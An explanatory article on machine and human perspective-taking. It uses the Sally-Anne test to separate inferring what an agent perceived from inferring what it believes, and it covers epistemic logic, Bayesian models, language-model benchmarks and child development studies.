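# Inferring What Another Agent Perceives and What It Believes: The Two-Step Problem in Machine Perspective-Taking

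## What does it mean to work out what another agent sees, knows or believes?

The Sally-Anne test is a short puppet play that psychologists use to find out whether a child can understand that someone else holds a belief the child knows to be false. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave it its usual form in 1985, adapting an earlier story by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne hides the marble in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" has reported where the marble really is, which Sally has no way of knowing. Psychologists call this an egocentric error, meaning that the child answers from its own view of the facts instead of Sally's.

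In a recorded talk from the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health (ACAMH), Frith explains the reasoning behind the right answer. Sally was not there, so she does not know that the marble has left the basket, and so she has a false belief about where it is. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits this reasoning into two steps. *Perception inference* is working out whether Sally saw Anne move the marble. *Perception-to-belief inference* is working out where Sally will look, given that she did not see it.

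The first question is who was in the room and when. The second is what a person with exactly that information would believe. A mistake on either question can lead to the same wrong answer. Someone may know that Sally was outside and still say she will look in the box. Someone else may wrongly think Sally watched through the door, and correctly infer from this that she will look in the box.

Working out what another agent sees, knows or believes is part of a wider ability called *theory of mind*, a term David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced in a 1978 paper about chimpanzees. It means attributing perceptions, beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and using them to predict behaviour. "Agent" is the usual word because the other party may be a person, an animal, a robot or a character in a story. The term "theory of mind" is less settled for machines. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal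 Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that researchers have tried to build the ability into machines without first defining it rigorously, and proposes a formal definition. The looser psychological sense is enough to follow the tests.

### Access, perception, belief and knowledge

An agent has *perceptual access* to an event or fact if they are in a position to see, hear or otherwise sense it. Walls, distance, darkness and closed eyes all block it. *Perception* is what the agent actually takes in and how it appears to them.

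The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines *belief* as the attitude people have whenever they "take something to be the case or regard it as true". Belief does not require conscious thought. Sally, out on her walk, is probably not thinking about marbles, but she still believes that hers is in the basket. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the person believes it to be, and false otherwise. Believing something also typically disposes a person to act as if it were true, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. This is why the experimenter can ask where Sally will *look* and learn something about what the child thinks Sally *believes*. The question also assumes that Sally wants her marble back.

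*Knowledge* requires more. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge before belief*, list several marks of it. Nobody can know something false. Knowledge is not tied to one sense, so Sally can learn about the move by sight or by hearing. It also takes more than a belief that happens to be true. If Anne moves the marble to the box and puts it back before Sally returns, Sally's belief that it is in the basket is true only by luck. Phillips and colleagues add that people can recognise knowledge they do not share. A child who went out with Sally could judge that Anne knows where the marble is, without being able to say where.

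In the basic Sally-Anne story these things line up neatly: no access, so no perception, so an out-of-date belief. They often come apart.

An agent can have access to an event and still not perceive it. Suppose Sally stays in the room, facing the basket with a clear view, but misses Anne moving the marble to the box because she is reading a message on her phone. A reasoner who checks only whether Sally was present will wrongly predict that she looks in the box. Many test stories rule this situation out. Jung and colleagues point out that in ToMi, a widely used collection of short stories with questions, characters are presumed to observe everything that happens in the room they are in.

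An agent can also come to believe something without having seen it. If Sally misses the move but Anne confesses it when Sally returns, Sally will look in the box. In some of the written group conversations in FANToM, a character leaves, the others go on talking, and when the character returns, they pass on what was said. Anyone working out what an agent perceived therefore has to keep track of what others told the agent as well as what the agent witnessed.

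An agent can also see an object clearly and misread it. Moll, Meltzoff and colleagues (2012), in *Taking Versus Confronting Visual Perspectives in Preschool Children*, mention a sponge that looks like a rock, a stock object in developmental psychology. Someone who sees it on a table and has never touched it will believe it is a rock. A milder version of the problem comes from seeing too little. The experiments in *Conceptual perspective taking* (1988) concern an observer who can see only part of an object. A child who already knows what the whole object is has to realise that the observer, who has the same view but lacks that knowledge, may be unable to say what the visible part belongs to.

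### True beliefs, false beliefs and beliefs about beliefs

A *false-belief case*, such as the standard Sally-Anne story, is a test item in which the agent missed a change, so its belief no longer fits the facts. In the matching *true-belief case*, Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, or hears about it afterwards, so the right answer is the box. Tests need true-belief cases because a child or program that has merely learned to answer "where Sally left it" will pass every false-belief story but fail these.

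Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Gross, in *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism*, illustrates this with the same two dolls. What Sally thinks about the marble is a *first-order belief*, and what Anne thinks Sally thinks about it is a *second-order belief*.

Each order of belief depends on its own perceptual facts. Suppose Sally, on her way out, stops at the window and watches Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, and Anne does not notice her. Sally correctly believes the marble is in the box, but Anne wrongly thinks Sally still believes it is in the basket. To infer Anne's belief correctly, a reasoner must work out whether Anne saw Sally watching. Relying only on the fact that Sally saw the marble move leads to the wrong answer.

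### What another agent sees, and how it looks

"Did she see it?" is often not a yes-or-no question, although we have treated it as one so far. Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking, following work by John Flavell and his colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s.

A card lying flat on a table between two people shows a large 6 to the person on the near side. If someone stands a folder upright between the card and the person on the far side, that person can no longer see the numeral. Working out whether another agent can see something is called *Level 1 perspective-taking*. Without the folder, both people see the card, but the person on the far side sees a 9. Working out how something looks from another agent's position is called *Level 2 perspective-taking*.

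In *Direct and indirect measures of Level-2 perspective-taking in children and adults*, Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly (2011) showed participants a cartoon figure on the far side of a table, with a single digit (0, 6, 8 or 9) on either the table or the wall. On the wall, every digit looks the same to the participant and the figure. On the table, a 0 or an 8 also looks the same to both because it looks the same upside down, but the participant's 6 is the figure's 9, and vice versa. The figure can see the digit in every picture, so the Level 1 answer never changes, and any extra difficulty with the 6 and the 9 on the table must come from how the digit looks to each of them.

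For Level 1, as Pető, Elekes and Király (2024) describe it in *Online level-2 perspective taking for newly learnt symbols*, tracing a line from the agent's eyes to the object is enough to establish whether the agent can see it. Level 2 requires a representation of how the object looks to the agent. Geometry helps a great deal with this, but it is not always enough, because how an object looks can depend on more than the viewer's position. Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), in *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*, give the example of a woman who hands her elderly husband his glasses because she knows that the page, though sharp to her, will be blurred to him.

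Researchers differ on whether to classify left-right judgements as Level 2 perspective-taking. *Autistic Adults Show Similar Performance and Sensitivity to Social Cues* gives as a Level 2 example a cup that is on one person's right and on the left of someone sitting opposite. Surtees, Apperly and Samson class such judgements separately, as spatial perspective-taking, because they need not involve a mind. A book can be to the left of a chair, and a person who shuts her eyes loses her visual perspective on the book, but its position relative to her stays the same. Counting left-right judgements as Level 2 does little harm, provided one remembers that a correct answer may show only an understanding of spatial layout.

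Both levels belong to the first step, perception inference, and a mistake at either one carries through to the inferred belief. Suppose the card on the table gives a room number. A reasoner who works out only that the person opposite can see the card will expect her to go to room 6, but she sees a 9 and goes to room 9. The reasoner's mistake was in working out what she saw, not in inferring her belief from it.

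### Why a single score hides the step that failed

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue or answer the text it is given. A vision-language model takes images or video as well as text, and answers in text. Researchers compare these models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually score them by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right.

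*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows how these tests usually work. It tested 22 language models on 8,513 items across 46 kinds of task, most of them adapted from psychology. Each question follows a short written scene and offers four options, one of them correct. A model that favours option A, for example, could gain or lose marks because of where the correct answer appears, so Tong and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in different orders and averaged the results.

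The best models scored above 80 per cent overall, but the median accuracy on items about what another person perceives was about 20 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, since the median includes weak models from 2023 as well as the leaders of late 2025, but Tong and colleagues report these items as a bottleneck for every model they tested. Complete failure on one of the 46 tasks lowers a model's average by only about two points, so a high overall score can hide it. The 20 per cent is also slightly below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. This suggests that the models favoured a particular wrong option, perhaps the one that matches their own information about the scene, although the score alone can't confirm this.

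Splitting the average by topic helps when some questions ask about perception directly, as in that case, but not when every question is about belief. Suppose four programs take a test in which Sally was out in half the stories and stayed and watched in the other half.

| What the program does | Sally was out (right answer: basket) | Sally watched (right answer: box) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
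| Works out what Sally saw, then what she believes | basket | box | 100% |
| Assumes that Sally always saw the move, then reasons correctly | box | box | 50% |
| Knows whether Sally saw the move, but names the marble's real place anyway | box | box | 50% |
| Always names the place where Sally left the marble | basket | basket | 50% |

Three quite different programs score 50 per cent on the test. One always names the place where Sally left the marble, so it fails whenever she watched it being moved, and reporting the two kinds of story separately exposes this. Separate scores can't distinguish the other two programs, because they give the same answer to every belief question. One is wrong about what Sally saw, while the other is right about what she saw but doesn't use that information to answer.

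Stricter marking does not solve this problem. For FANToM, Jung and colleagues give a model credit only if it correctly answers five types of question about the same piece of information, so it is less likely to pass by luck. But a model that earns no credit may have answered any of the five incorrectly.

A different question does separate the two programs. Jung and colleagues ask a model to list who perceived each sentence of a story. In another run, they give the model the correct list and then ask about belief, which is called the *given-access condition* here. When told that Sally did not see the move, the program that had assumed she saw everything now answers "the basket", while the program that ignores what she saw still answers "the box".

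## Why does working out a belief depend on first working out a perception?

Sally's belief about the marble changes only if something reaches her. She might see the marble move or hear it drop, or Anne might tell her. If it moves while she is out in the garden, her belief stays as it was. Anyone who wants to predict what she believes after a series of events therefore has to know which of them reached her. The procedure has four steps:

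1. List the events in the order they happened.
2. Mark each event by whether the agent perceived it.
3. Set aside the events the agent did not perceive.
4. Start from what the agent believed at the outset and update that belief on each remaining event in turn.

In the standard Sally-Anne story, Sally perceives everything except Anne moving the marble from the basket to the box. In the events she perceives, the marble never leaves the basket, so she will look for it there. If she watches the move through the keyhole, the marble's movements stay the same and only her perception changes, but now she will look in the box. This means nobody can infer Sally's belief from the marble's movements alone.

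For the location of an object, the last step is almost trivial. The agent believes the object is where she last perceived it, because each new sighting replaces the one before. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, call this relation *registration*. An agent registers an object at a place if and only if she most recently encountered it there. Distance, lighting, posture and opaque barriers determine what she encounters. Butterfill and Apperly offer registration as a simple stand-in for belief that an infant or a chimpanzee might track without any concept of belief. It is good enough for the Sally-Anne task, but it can't cover everything people believe, since nobody can register an object that never existed.

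Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, turn the same idea into something a planning program can run. An *observation function* takes the full state of the world and returns the part that a given agent can see. The program finds the last moment when the agent could see the fact in question, and a *retrieval function* looks up the value it had then. The agent keeps believing that value until she sees evidence that it has changed.

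In their example, two agents, here called Ada and Ben, can read a number in a box only by peeking in. Ada peeks, sees a 2 and steps back. A hidden third party subtracts 1. Ben then peeks and sees a 1 while Ada watches him. Ada still believes the number is 2, and she uses this out-of-date information to infer that Ben saw a 2 and believes the same. Ben makes the same kind of mistake about her. Each is right that the other looked but wrong about what the other saw, so knowing only whether each agent looked would not be enough to work out their beliefs correctly.

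Not seeing something can also be evidence. If Sally lifts the lid of the basket and sees no marble, she learns that it has gone, because she would see it if it were still there. Hu and colleagues include this check by discarding a remembered value when the agent would now see it if it were still true, but doesn't. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, make a similar distinction. Someone who has looked inside a cabinet and found it empty has evidence that the object is elsewhere, but for someone who has never opened it, the object could still be inside.

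Liao and colleagues also tested their system with and without separate records of what each character had perceived. They took 50 story scenarios and varied where an object moved and whether a character had access to the move. The system gave the object's real location correctly every time in both cases. When a character had missed the move, the system's accuracy on that character's belief was 22 per cent without the records and 99 per cent with them.

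### Who observes the event

Dynamic epistemic logic describes how events change what agents know and believe. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander uses it to analyze the Sally-Anne story, and his first attempt goes wrong in an instructive way.

A state in this logic is a set of possible worlds with arrows between them. Sally's arrows run from a world to the worlds she thinks she might be in, and she believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. Before Anne touches the marble, there is a single world, with the marble in the basket, and both characters' arrows loop back to it.

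An action has a similar structure. Anne's move has two possible events, "the marble goes from the basket to the box", which is what really happens, and "nothing happens". From the real event, Anne's arrow loops back because she knows what she is doing, while Sally's arrow leads to "nothing happens". The new state pairs the old world with each event. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another exactly when that agent has an arrow between their worlds and an arrow between their events. This gives a real world, with the marble in the box, and a second world, with the marble still in the basket. Sally's arrow leads from the real world to the second one, so she falsely believes the marble is in the basket.

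That is the right answer. But if Sally stays in the room and watches everything, the same calculation still gives her a false belief, because the description of Anne's action includes Sally's ignorance of it. In reality, whether Sally is ignorant of the action depends on where she is when it happens.

Bolander's repair is to add a statement to the state, "Sally sees Anne", and make Sally's arrow depend on it. If the statement is true when Anne acts, the arrow loops back to the real event. If it is false, the arrow leads to "nothing happens". He then needs only two kinds of action. The expression do(*i*, φ) means that agent *i* makes φ true, and oc(φ) changes who observes whom. The story becomes:

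- do(Sally, the marble is in the basket)
- oc(Sally stops seeing Anne, and Anne stops seeing Sally)
- do(Anne, the marble is in the box and no longer in the basket)
- oc(Sally and Anne see each other again)

Without the two oc lines, Sally ends up believing the marble is in the box, as she should. In the logic, her belief depends on what she sees, because nobody can draw her arrow for Anne's action without first settling whether "Sally sees Anne" is true.

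Because the statement about who sees whom is part of the state, agents can have false beliefs about it too. In Bolander's second example, which also has an unnoticed watcher at the window, John peeks in as Mary moves some chocolate from the drawer where he left it to a box. In the real world "John sees Mary" is true, so John believes the chocolate is in the box. In the world Mary thinks she is in, the statement is false, so there John still believes the chocolate is in the drawer. Mary therefore believes that John believes it is in the drawer. The expression for Mary's action has the same form as the one for Anne's. Without the repair, the action would need at least three events, and its arrows would already have to specify who is wrong about whom.

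In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) implemented this kind of reasoning on a humanoid robot. Neural networks turn the robot's sensor input into descriptions of actions, and the robot then uses the logic to infer beliefs. It passed a range of false-belief tasks involving people.

### When the reasoner is unsure what the agent saw

Suppose the door was ajar, and there is a 20 per cent chance that Sally saw Anne move the marble. If she saw it, she will look in the box. Otherwise she still believes that it is in the basket and will look there. The chance that she looks in the basket is

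$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8,$$

or 80 per cent. A reasoner who rounds "probably didn't see" to "didn't see" before moving on will predict the basket with certainty, and will be overconfident.

Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, model the story as a network of five variables: where the toy is, whether Sally could see it move, where she thinks it is, what she wants, and where she looks. They compare two versions. In one, Sally's belief always matches the toy's actual location, so she looks in the box if she wants her toy. The other adds one arrow, from visual access to belief, which makes a false belief possible.

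This second version also includes γ (gamma), the chance that Sally comes to believe in the new location for a reason outside the story even though she did not see the move, perhaps because her sister tells her. If γ is 10 per cent, the chance that she looks in the basket falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Both versions include ε (epsilon), the chance that she wants something other than the toy, in which case she is equally likely to go to either place. If ε is also 10 per cent, that chance of looking in the basket becomes 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.70.

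Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extend this to agents who move around and look for things. Their model is a well-known example of Bayesian theory of mind, which Cuzzolin describes as the mainstream way of handling uncertainty in this field. For a single action, its central equation is

$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D) \times \Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0) \times \Pr(P \mid S) \times \Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

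The left-hand side is what an observer wants to know: how probable a given combination of beliefs, desires, percept and situation is, given the action the agent took. The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer works out the right-hand side for every combination and scales the results to add up to one. The symbols are:

- *S* is the situation: where things are, and where the agent is.
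- *P* is the percept, what the agent sees.
- *B*₀ is the agent's belief before seeing it and *B*₁ the belief afterwards. *B* stands for the two together.
- *D* is what the agent wants.
- *A* is what the agent does.

The last factor, Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*), is the observer's starting assumption about the agent and the situation. Pr(*P* | *S*) is perception inference. Baker and colleagues compute it from the area the agent could see by looking in every direction from where it stands, with walls blocking the view. Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) is perception-to-belief inference, which updates the old belief using the new percept. Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) links belief and desire to action. The agent usually, but not always, does what best serves its desires given its beliefs. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where expected utility is how well the agent can expect the action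 to turn out, minus the effort. When β (beta) is zero, the agent acts at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably.

*S* does not appear in the belief-update factor, so the situation can affect the new belief only through the percept or through what the agent already believed. Bolander's arrows represent the same dependence, but with true and false instead of probabilities.

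Baker and colleagues tested the model on scenes of a student looking for lunch. In one, he leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. People judge that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck was probably round the corner, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. Sixteen participants rated 73 such scenes. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

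The researchers also tested a simplified version of the model in which the agent always knows the true state of the world, so percepts make no difference. The correlation was still 0.72 for desires, but for beliefs it was −0.02, essentially no relationship.

The agents in that experiment can in effect see behind them. Zhou and Kong (2026), in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, use a narrower field of view, for example 120 degrees, in a task where agent A must predict where agent B thinks A is standing. If A is within 60 degrees of the direction B is facing, A bases the prediction on what B can see. Outside that range, A uses sound and movement instead, since B may still have a rough idea of where A is from, for example, footsteps. The mark in the four-step procedure may therefore have to record both whether the event reached the agent and through which sense.

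### How errors in the two steps combine

Suppose a question has two answers, and a wrong judgement about access flips the conclusion that follows. Let *q* be the probability that the reasoner judges access correctly. Let *r* be the probability that it then draws the conclusion that fits its judgement, whether or not that judgement is right.

There are two ways to reach the right answer. The reasoner can get both steps right, with probability *qr*. Or it can get both wrong, with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*): it thinks that Sally saw the move, ought to conclude "the box", and by a slip says "the basket". If the two kinds of mistake are independent,

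$$\text{accuracy} = qr + (1-q)(1-r)$$

With *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The reasoner is right about access 80 per cent of the time and draws the fitting conclusion 90 per cent of the time, but answers only 74 per cent of the questions correctly. Two of those 74 percentage points are luck, from cases where both steps go wrong and the errors cancel. With three possible locations, a slip in the second step can lead to either of two other locations. If slips divide evenly between them, the lucky share falls to one point and accuracy to 73 per cent.

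The formula also has a more revealing form:

$$\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 2\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})(r - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

If the reasoner only guesses about access, *q* is a half, the right-hand side is zero, and accuracy is 50 per cent no matter how well it reasons about belief afterwards. Swapping *q* and *r* doesn't change the accuracy. A reasoner with 90 per cent on access and 80 per cent on belief also scores 74 per cent, so you can't tell from the score which step is weaker.

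The given-access condition makes it possible to estimate *q* and *r* separately. Telling the reasoner correctly who saw what sets *q* to 1, so accuracy equals *r*. If the score rises from 74 to 90 per cent, *r* is 0.9 and the formula gives *q* = 0.8. Perfect access judgements would therefore raise this reasoner's accuracy from 74 to 90 per cent, while perfect belief reasoning would raise it only to 80.

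So far *q* has been the same for every story, which is unlikely in practice. A reasoner that tends to assume everyone saw everything will make all its access mistakes in false-belief cases. In true-belief cases the agent really did see the move, so the assumption happens to be right. Suppose it judges access correctly in every true-belief story but in only 60 per cent of the false-belief stories, with *r* still at 0.9:

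| Type of story | Access judged correctly | Correct answers about belief |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 100% | 90% |
| False belief | 60% | 58% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 80% | 74% |

The average is the same 74 per cent as before, but the true-belief stories do not reveal the problem, so the same reasoner would score higher on a test with more of them. Stories in which nothing moves while the agent is away have a similar effect, because the old location is also the current one and a mistake about access does not change the answer.

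Independence is the weakest assumption here. Many errors in belief reasoning are egocentric, meaning that the reasoner names the object's real location. Suppose all of them are. In a false-belief story, a reasoner who wrongly thinks Sally saw the move will say "the box", and an egocentric error also produces "the box", so the second error never cancels the first. Accuracy then drops from 58 to 54 per cent on false-belief stories but rises to 100 per cent on true-belief stories, where the egocentric answer is correct. The overall score rises to 77 per cent although the reasoner is no better at either step. An overall score therefore gives only rough estimates of *q* and *r*, and asking directly who saw what measures *q* better.

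### Where the dependence bends

The simplest exception is testimony. Liao and colleagues describe a scene in which Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet. He hasn't seen a magazine there, but he may well come to believe there is one. Their system adds an event to an agent's record if the agent saw it, heard it or did it. It therefore adds Jessica's remark to Kevin's record, but only as something she said, because that is all he perceived. If she believes the magazine is on the table, she is probably trying to mislead him. Whether he should believe her is a question about evidence, which comes up later. But the remark can influence him only if he hears it, so a reasoner still has to work out what he heard.

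Bolander's logic does not cover the case where Sally wrongly believes that the marble is in the basket and Anne truthfully announces that it is in the box. The standard treatment of announcements leaves Sally with contradictory beliefs. He suggests a different type of model for revising false beliefs and handling lies.

People also form beliefs about events they neither witnessed nor heard about. Bolander notes that Sally might suspect the move if she knows that Anne wants the marble for herself. The last-seen rule then gives the wrong answer. The four-step procedure can still give the right one if "update" includes drawing conclusions and the list of events goes back to when Sally learned what Anne wants. The test story assumes that Sally does not think this way.

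Setting aside events that an agent did not perceive can also lead to the wrong prediction about its beliefs. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, discuss a well-known experiment in which people watch a video and count how often the players in white pass a basketball. About half fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume walking through the middle of the group. If the unnoticed event is set aside, these viewers keep whatever beliefs they had about gorillas in the video, which for most people means no opinion. But people often believe that what they did not notice did not happen. Belardinelli and Bolander therefore add default values, which let an inattentive viewer go from having no opinion to believing that there was no gorilla. Predicting this belief requires knowing both that the viewer missed the gorilla and what the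 viewer assumes about unnoticed events.

The procedure also starts from an earlier belief and assumes the agent still holds it. But someone can watch a marble go into a box and forget where it is by the next day, and then even a perfect list of what they perceived gives the wrong answer. In Goodman and colleagues' model, γ includes the chance that Sally forgets where she left the toy, but it is a single number and doesn't represent when people forget. *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* objects more broadly that epistemic logic may be unable to model how real agents reason about other minds because it idealises agents so heavily.

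The most serious challenge comes from reasoning backwards. An observer who sees what an agent does can often work out what the agent must have seen. In the numerical example, Sally had a 20 per cent chance of seeing the move and, if she missed it, a 10 per cent chance of learning about it in some other way. Suppose she comes in and goes straight to the box. Leaving aside the possibility that she wants something else, the probability that she saw the move is now

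$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.71$$

Her action has raised the observer's estimate of the probability of that perception from 20 to 71 per cent. The observer first inferred her belief from her action, then inferred her perception from that belief.

Baker and colleagues' second experiment asked people to watch an agent's movements and infer which of three food carts stood in each of three places they could not see into. The agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and either of the two preferred carts might be closed. In one scene, the agent looks at the northern spot, walks on until it can see the western one, and then returns to the north without checking the east. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west, so the Afghan cart must have been closed. The ratings of 176 participants correlated with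 the model's at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the version of the model without false beliefs.

Sometimes an observer doesn't even need to see the action. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger) models how people infer mental states from the traces someone leaves behind, as when an open door suggests that its owner left in a hurry. And if Sally says "I think it's in the basket", a listener who trusts her can learn what she believes without working out what she saw.

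A model can predict some of people's judgements about belief without representing perception at all, but the same approach can fail on other kinds of question. Baker and colleagues built a rival to their full model that used only the agent's movements towards or away from each place. It predicted people's judgements about beliefs in the food-truck scenes about as well as the full model did, with a correlation of 0.77. It did much worse on desires (0.62) and on the hidden carts (0.61), and the researchers had to fit its weights separately for each experiment, 10 for the trucks and 48 for the carts.

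These cases rule out the claim that a reasoner must always work out perception before belief. But an agent's beliefs still depend causally on the information that has reached it, what it already believed, and how it reasons and remembers. A reasoner can work forwards from these causes or backwards from a belief's effects, but working backwards requires an observed effect, such as an action, a remark or a trace. The standard Sally-Anne question is asked before Sally has looked for the marble or said anything, so a reasoner who has not worked out what she saw can only guess or rely on a shortcut.

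## Do children, adults and animals handle the two steps separately?

Children can usually say who saw what well before they can say what each person believes as a result, and in between they make mistakes that clearly belong to one step or the other. Adults rarely get either step wrong when someone asks them directly, but they can know that a person can't see an object and still act as though she could. Researchers dispute whether apes manage even the first step, because an ape that merely reacts to where a rival's head is pointing would often choose the same food as one that understands what the rival sees. Many tests of language models and vision-language models copy these experiments and may share their weaknesses.

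### Whether she sees it, and how it looks to her

In *The development in very young children of tacit knowledge concerning visual perception*, Lempers, Flavell and Flavell (1977) tested 60 children aged one to three at home on showing things, hiding things and working out what someone was looking at. At 18 months, children usually showed a picture by holding it flat, so that both people could see it. From age two, they turned it towards the other person. By two or two and a half, they took someone's hands away from her eyes before trying to show her something. Hiding came later than showing but was well established by three.

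A child could learn some of this as a routine, without thinking about what the other person sees. Moll and Tomasello (2006) therefore gave 72 children a less familiar problem in *Level 1 perspective-taking at 24 months of age*. An adult played with a child and two toys, then left the room. When he came back, one toy was in the open and the other was behind an upturned bucket, where only the child could see it. He looked towards both places and asked for help finding "the other toy". Two-year-olds who gave him a single toy chose the hidden one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when he asked for a toy without searching. The figure for 18-month-olds was 38 per cent in both cases.

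Level 2 seems to come later. In the turtle task, which Masangkay and colleagues introduced in 1974, a child and an adult sit on opposite sides of a picture of a turtle that is the right way up for the child. Children of four and a half and older said the adult saw the turtle upside down, while younger ones mostly said she saw it the right way up, as they did. Flavell and colleagues followed this up in 1981 with 51 three-year-olds. The children could say whether the experimenter saw the dog or the cat on a two-sided card, but did much worse on the turtle task.

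Part of children's difficulty comes from the question they are asked. Moll and colleagues used a yellow filter that made a blue object look green to an adult but not to the child. When the adult asked for "the green one", three-year-olds picked the right object on 71 per cent of trials. When they had to indicate what colour the same picture looked to each person, only 44 per cent of their answers were right. Children of four and a half scored 79 and 74 per cent on the two tasks. Moll and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds can take another person's view but can't yet contrast it with their own.

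This ability does not seem to be present in infancy. In *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024) showed toddlers of 14 and 15 months an actor who kept reaching for one of two pictures, for instance the face that was upright from his side of the table and upside down from theirs. The actor or the toddler then moved so that they shared a view, and the researchers measured how long the toddler looked when the actor reached for each picture. In seven experiments with 206 toddlers, looking times never showed that the toddlers had considered how the pictures looked to him. In a similar experiment with 32 toddlers, where a barrier hid one picture from the actor, they did take into account what he could see.

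Level 2 is still hard for four-year-olds, and falling back on their own view explains only some of their mistakes. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?*, asked 163 four-year-olds to pick the photograph that someone standing elsewhere would take. The children did worst when the photographer stood at 90 degrees to them, but they were most likely to choose their own view when the photographer stood directly opposite and the objects were geometric solids. Many of the mistakes at 90 degrees must therefore have had another cause, such as difficulty with the rotation.

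### From "she looked" to "she knows"

In 1988, Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner found that many three-year-olds and some four-year-olds could say whether another child had looked into a box, but often denied that the child who had looked knew what was inside. They did better on questions about their own knowledge. Their failure was almost entirely at the second step, since they knew that the other child had looked but did not use that fact to work out what the child knew.

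Pratt and Bryant objected in 1990 that the question, in effect "Does she know what is in the box, or does she not know that?", was confusing. When they tried it, most children interrupted halfway through. When they asked only "Does she know what's in the box?", three-year-olds did as well as four-year-olds, and both groups judged the other person's knowledge as accurately as their own.

The wording of the question can't be the whole explanation. In *The Role of Introspection in Children's Developing Theory of Mind*, Gonzales (2015) notes that Ruffman and Olson had used the plain question in 1989 and still found that children did better on questions about themselves. He suggests that Pratt and Bryant's procedure may have taught children to answer for the other person by giving the opposite of their own answer, which worked because in every trial one person had looked and the other had not.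 The warm-up questions, which asked which of the two people had some coloured tokens, may have given them practice at this. In Gonzales's own study of 66 children, three- and four-year-olds again found questions about the other person harder, while five-year-olds got nearly everything right. A second study with 43 children gave the same result. The gap therefore looks real, though it is smaller and occurs earlier than Wimmer and colleagues thought.

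*What children know about the source of their knowledge* found a similar gap when children explained how they themselves knew something. In three experiments, children aged three to five identified a hidden toy by seeing it, feeling it or hearing about it. Some answered "How do you know?" incorrectly, yet correctly reported who had seen the toy and who had felt it. These children did not connect the perception they reported to their knowledge of the toy.

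Children also infer knowing from seeing too readily. According to *Conceptual perspective taking*, children from about four to six tend to behave as if seeing part of an object were enough to know what the whole object is. They have learned that seeing leads to knowing, but not how much of an object someone has to see to know what it is.

In *The 'seeing-leads-to-knowing' deficit in autism*, 33 per cent of autistic participants passed a test derived from Pratt and Bryant's simpler method, as did 75 per cent of a comparison group with intellectual disabilities. Because the test was simpler, a complicated question is unlikely to explain the difference.

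### "She did not see, so she will get it wrong"

William Fabricius and his colleagues argue that many children who pass the Sally-Anne test have not understood false belief at all. On their account, these children use two rules, which Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, set out as follows:

1. Someone who sees a thing knows about it, and someone who does not see it does not know.
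2. Someone who knows gets it right, and someone who does not know gets it wrong.

Fabricius calls this *perceptual access reasoning*. In the standard story, it gives the right answer by elimination. Sally can't see the marble in the box, so she doesn't know it is there, so she will go to the wrong place, and the only wrong place is the basket. Someone can reach this answer without recognizing that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.

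Under the rules, "knowing" also lasts only as long as the situation in which the person saw the thing. Suppose Sally watches the marble go into the box, leaves the room and comes back. A child using the rules treats her return as a new situation. Sally can't see through the lid, so the child concludes that she doesn't know where the marble is and will go to the basket. The table compares this child with one who always names the marble's real place and one who reasons about belief.

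| Story | Names the real place | Uses the two access rules | Reasons about belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble moves to the box while Sally is out | box (wrong) | basket (right) | basket (right) |
| Sally watches the move and stays | box (right) | box (right) | box (right) |
| Sally watches the move, leaves and returns | box (right) | basket (wrong) | box (right) |
| Marble moves while she is out, and there is also an empty drawer | box (wrong) | basket or drawer | basket (right) |

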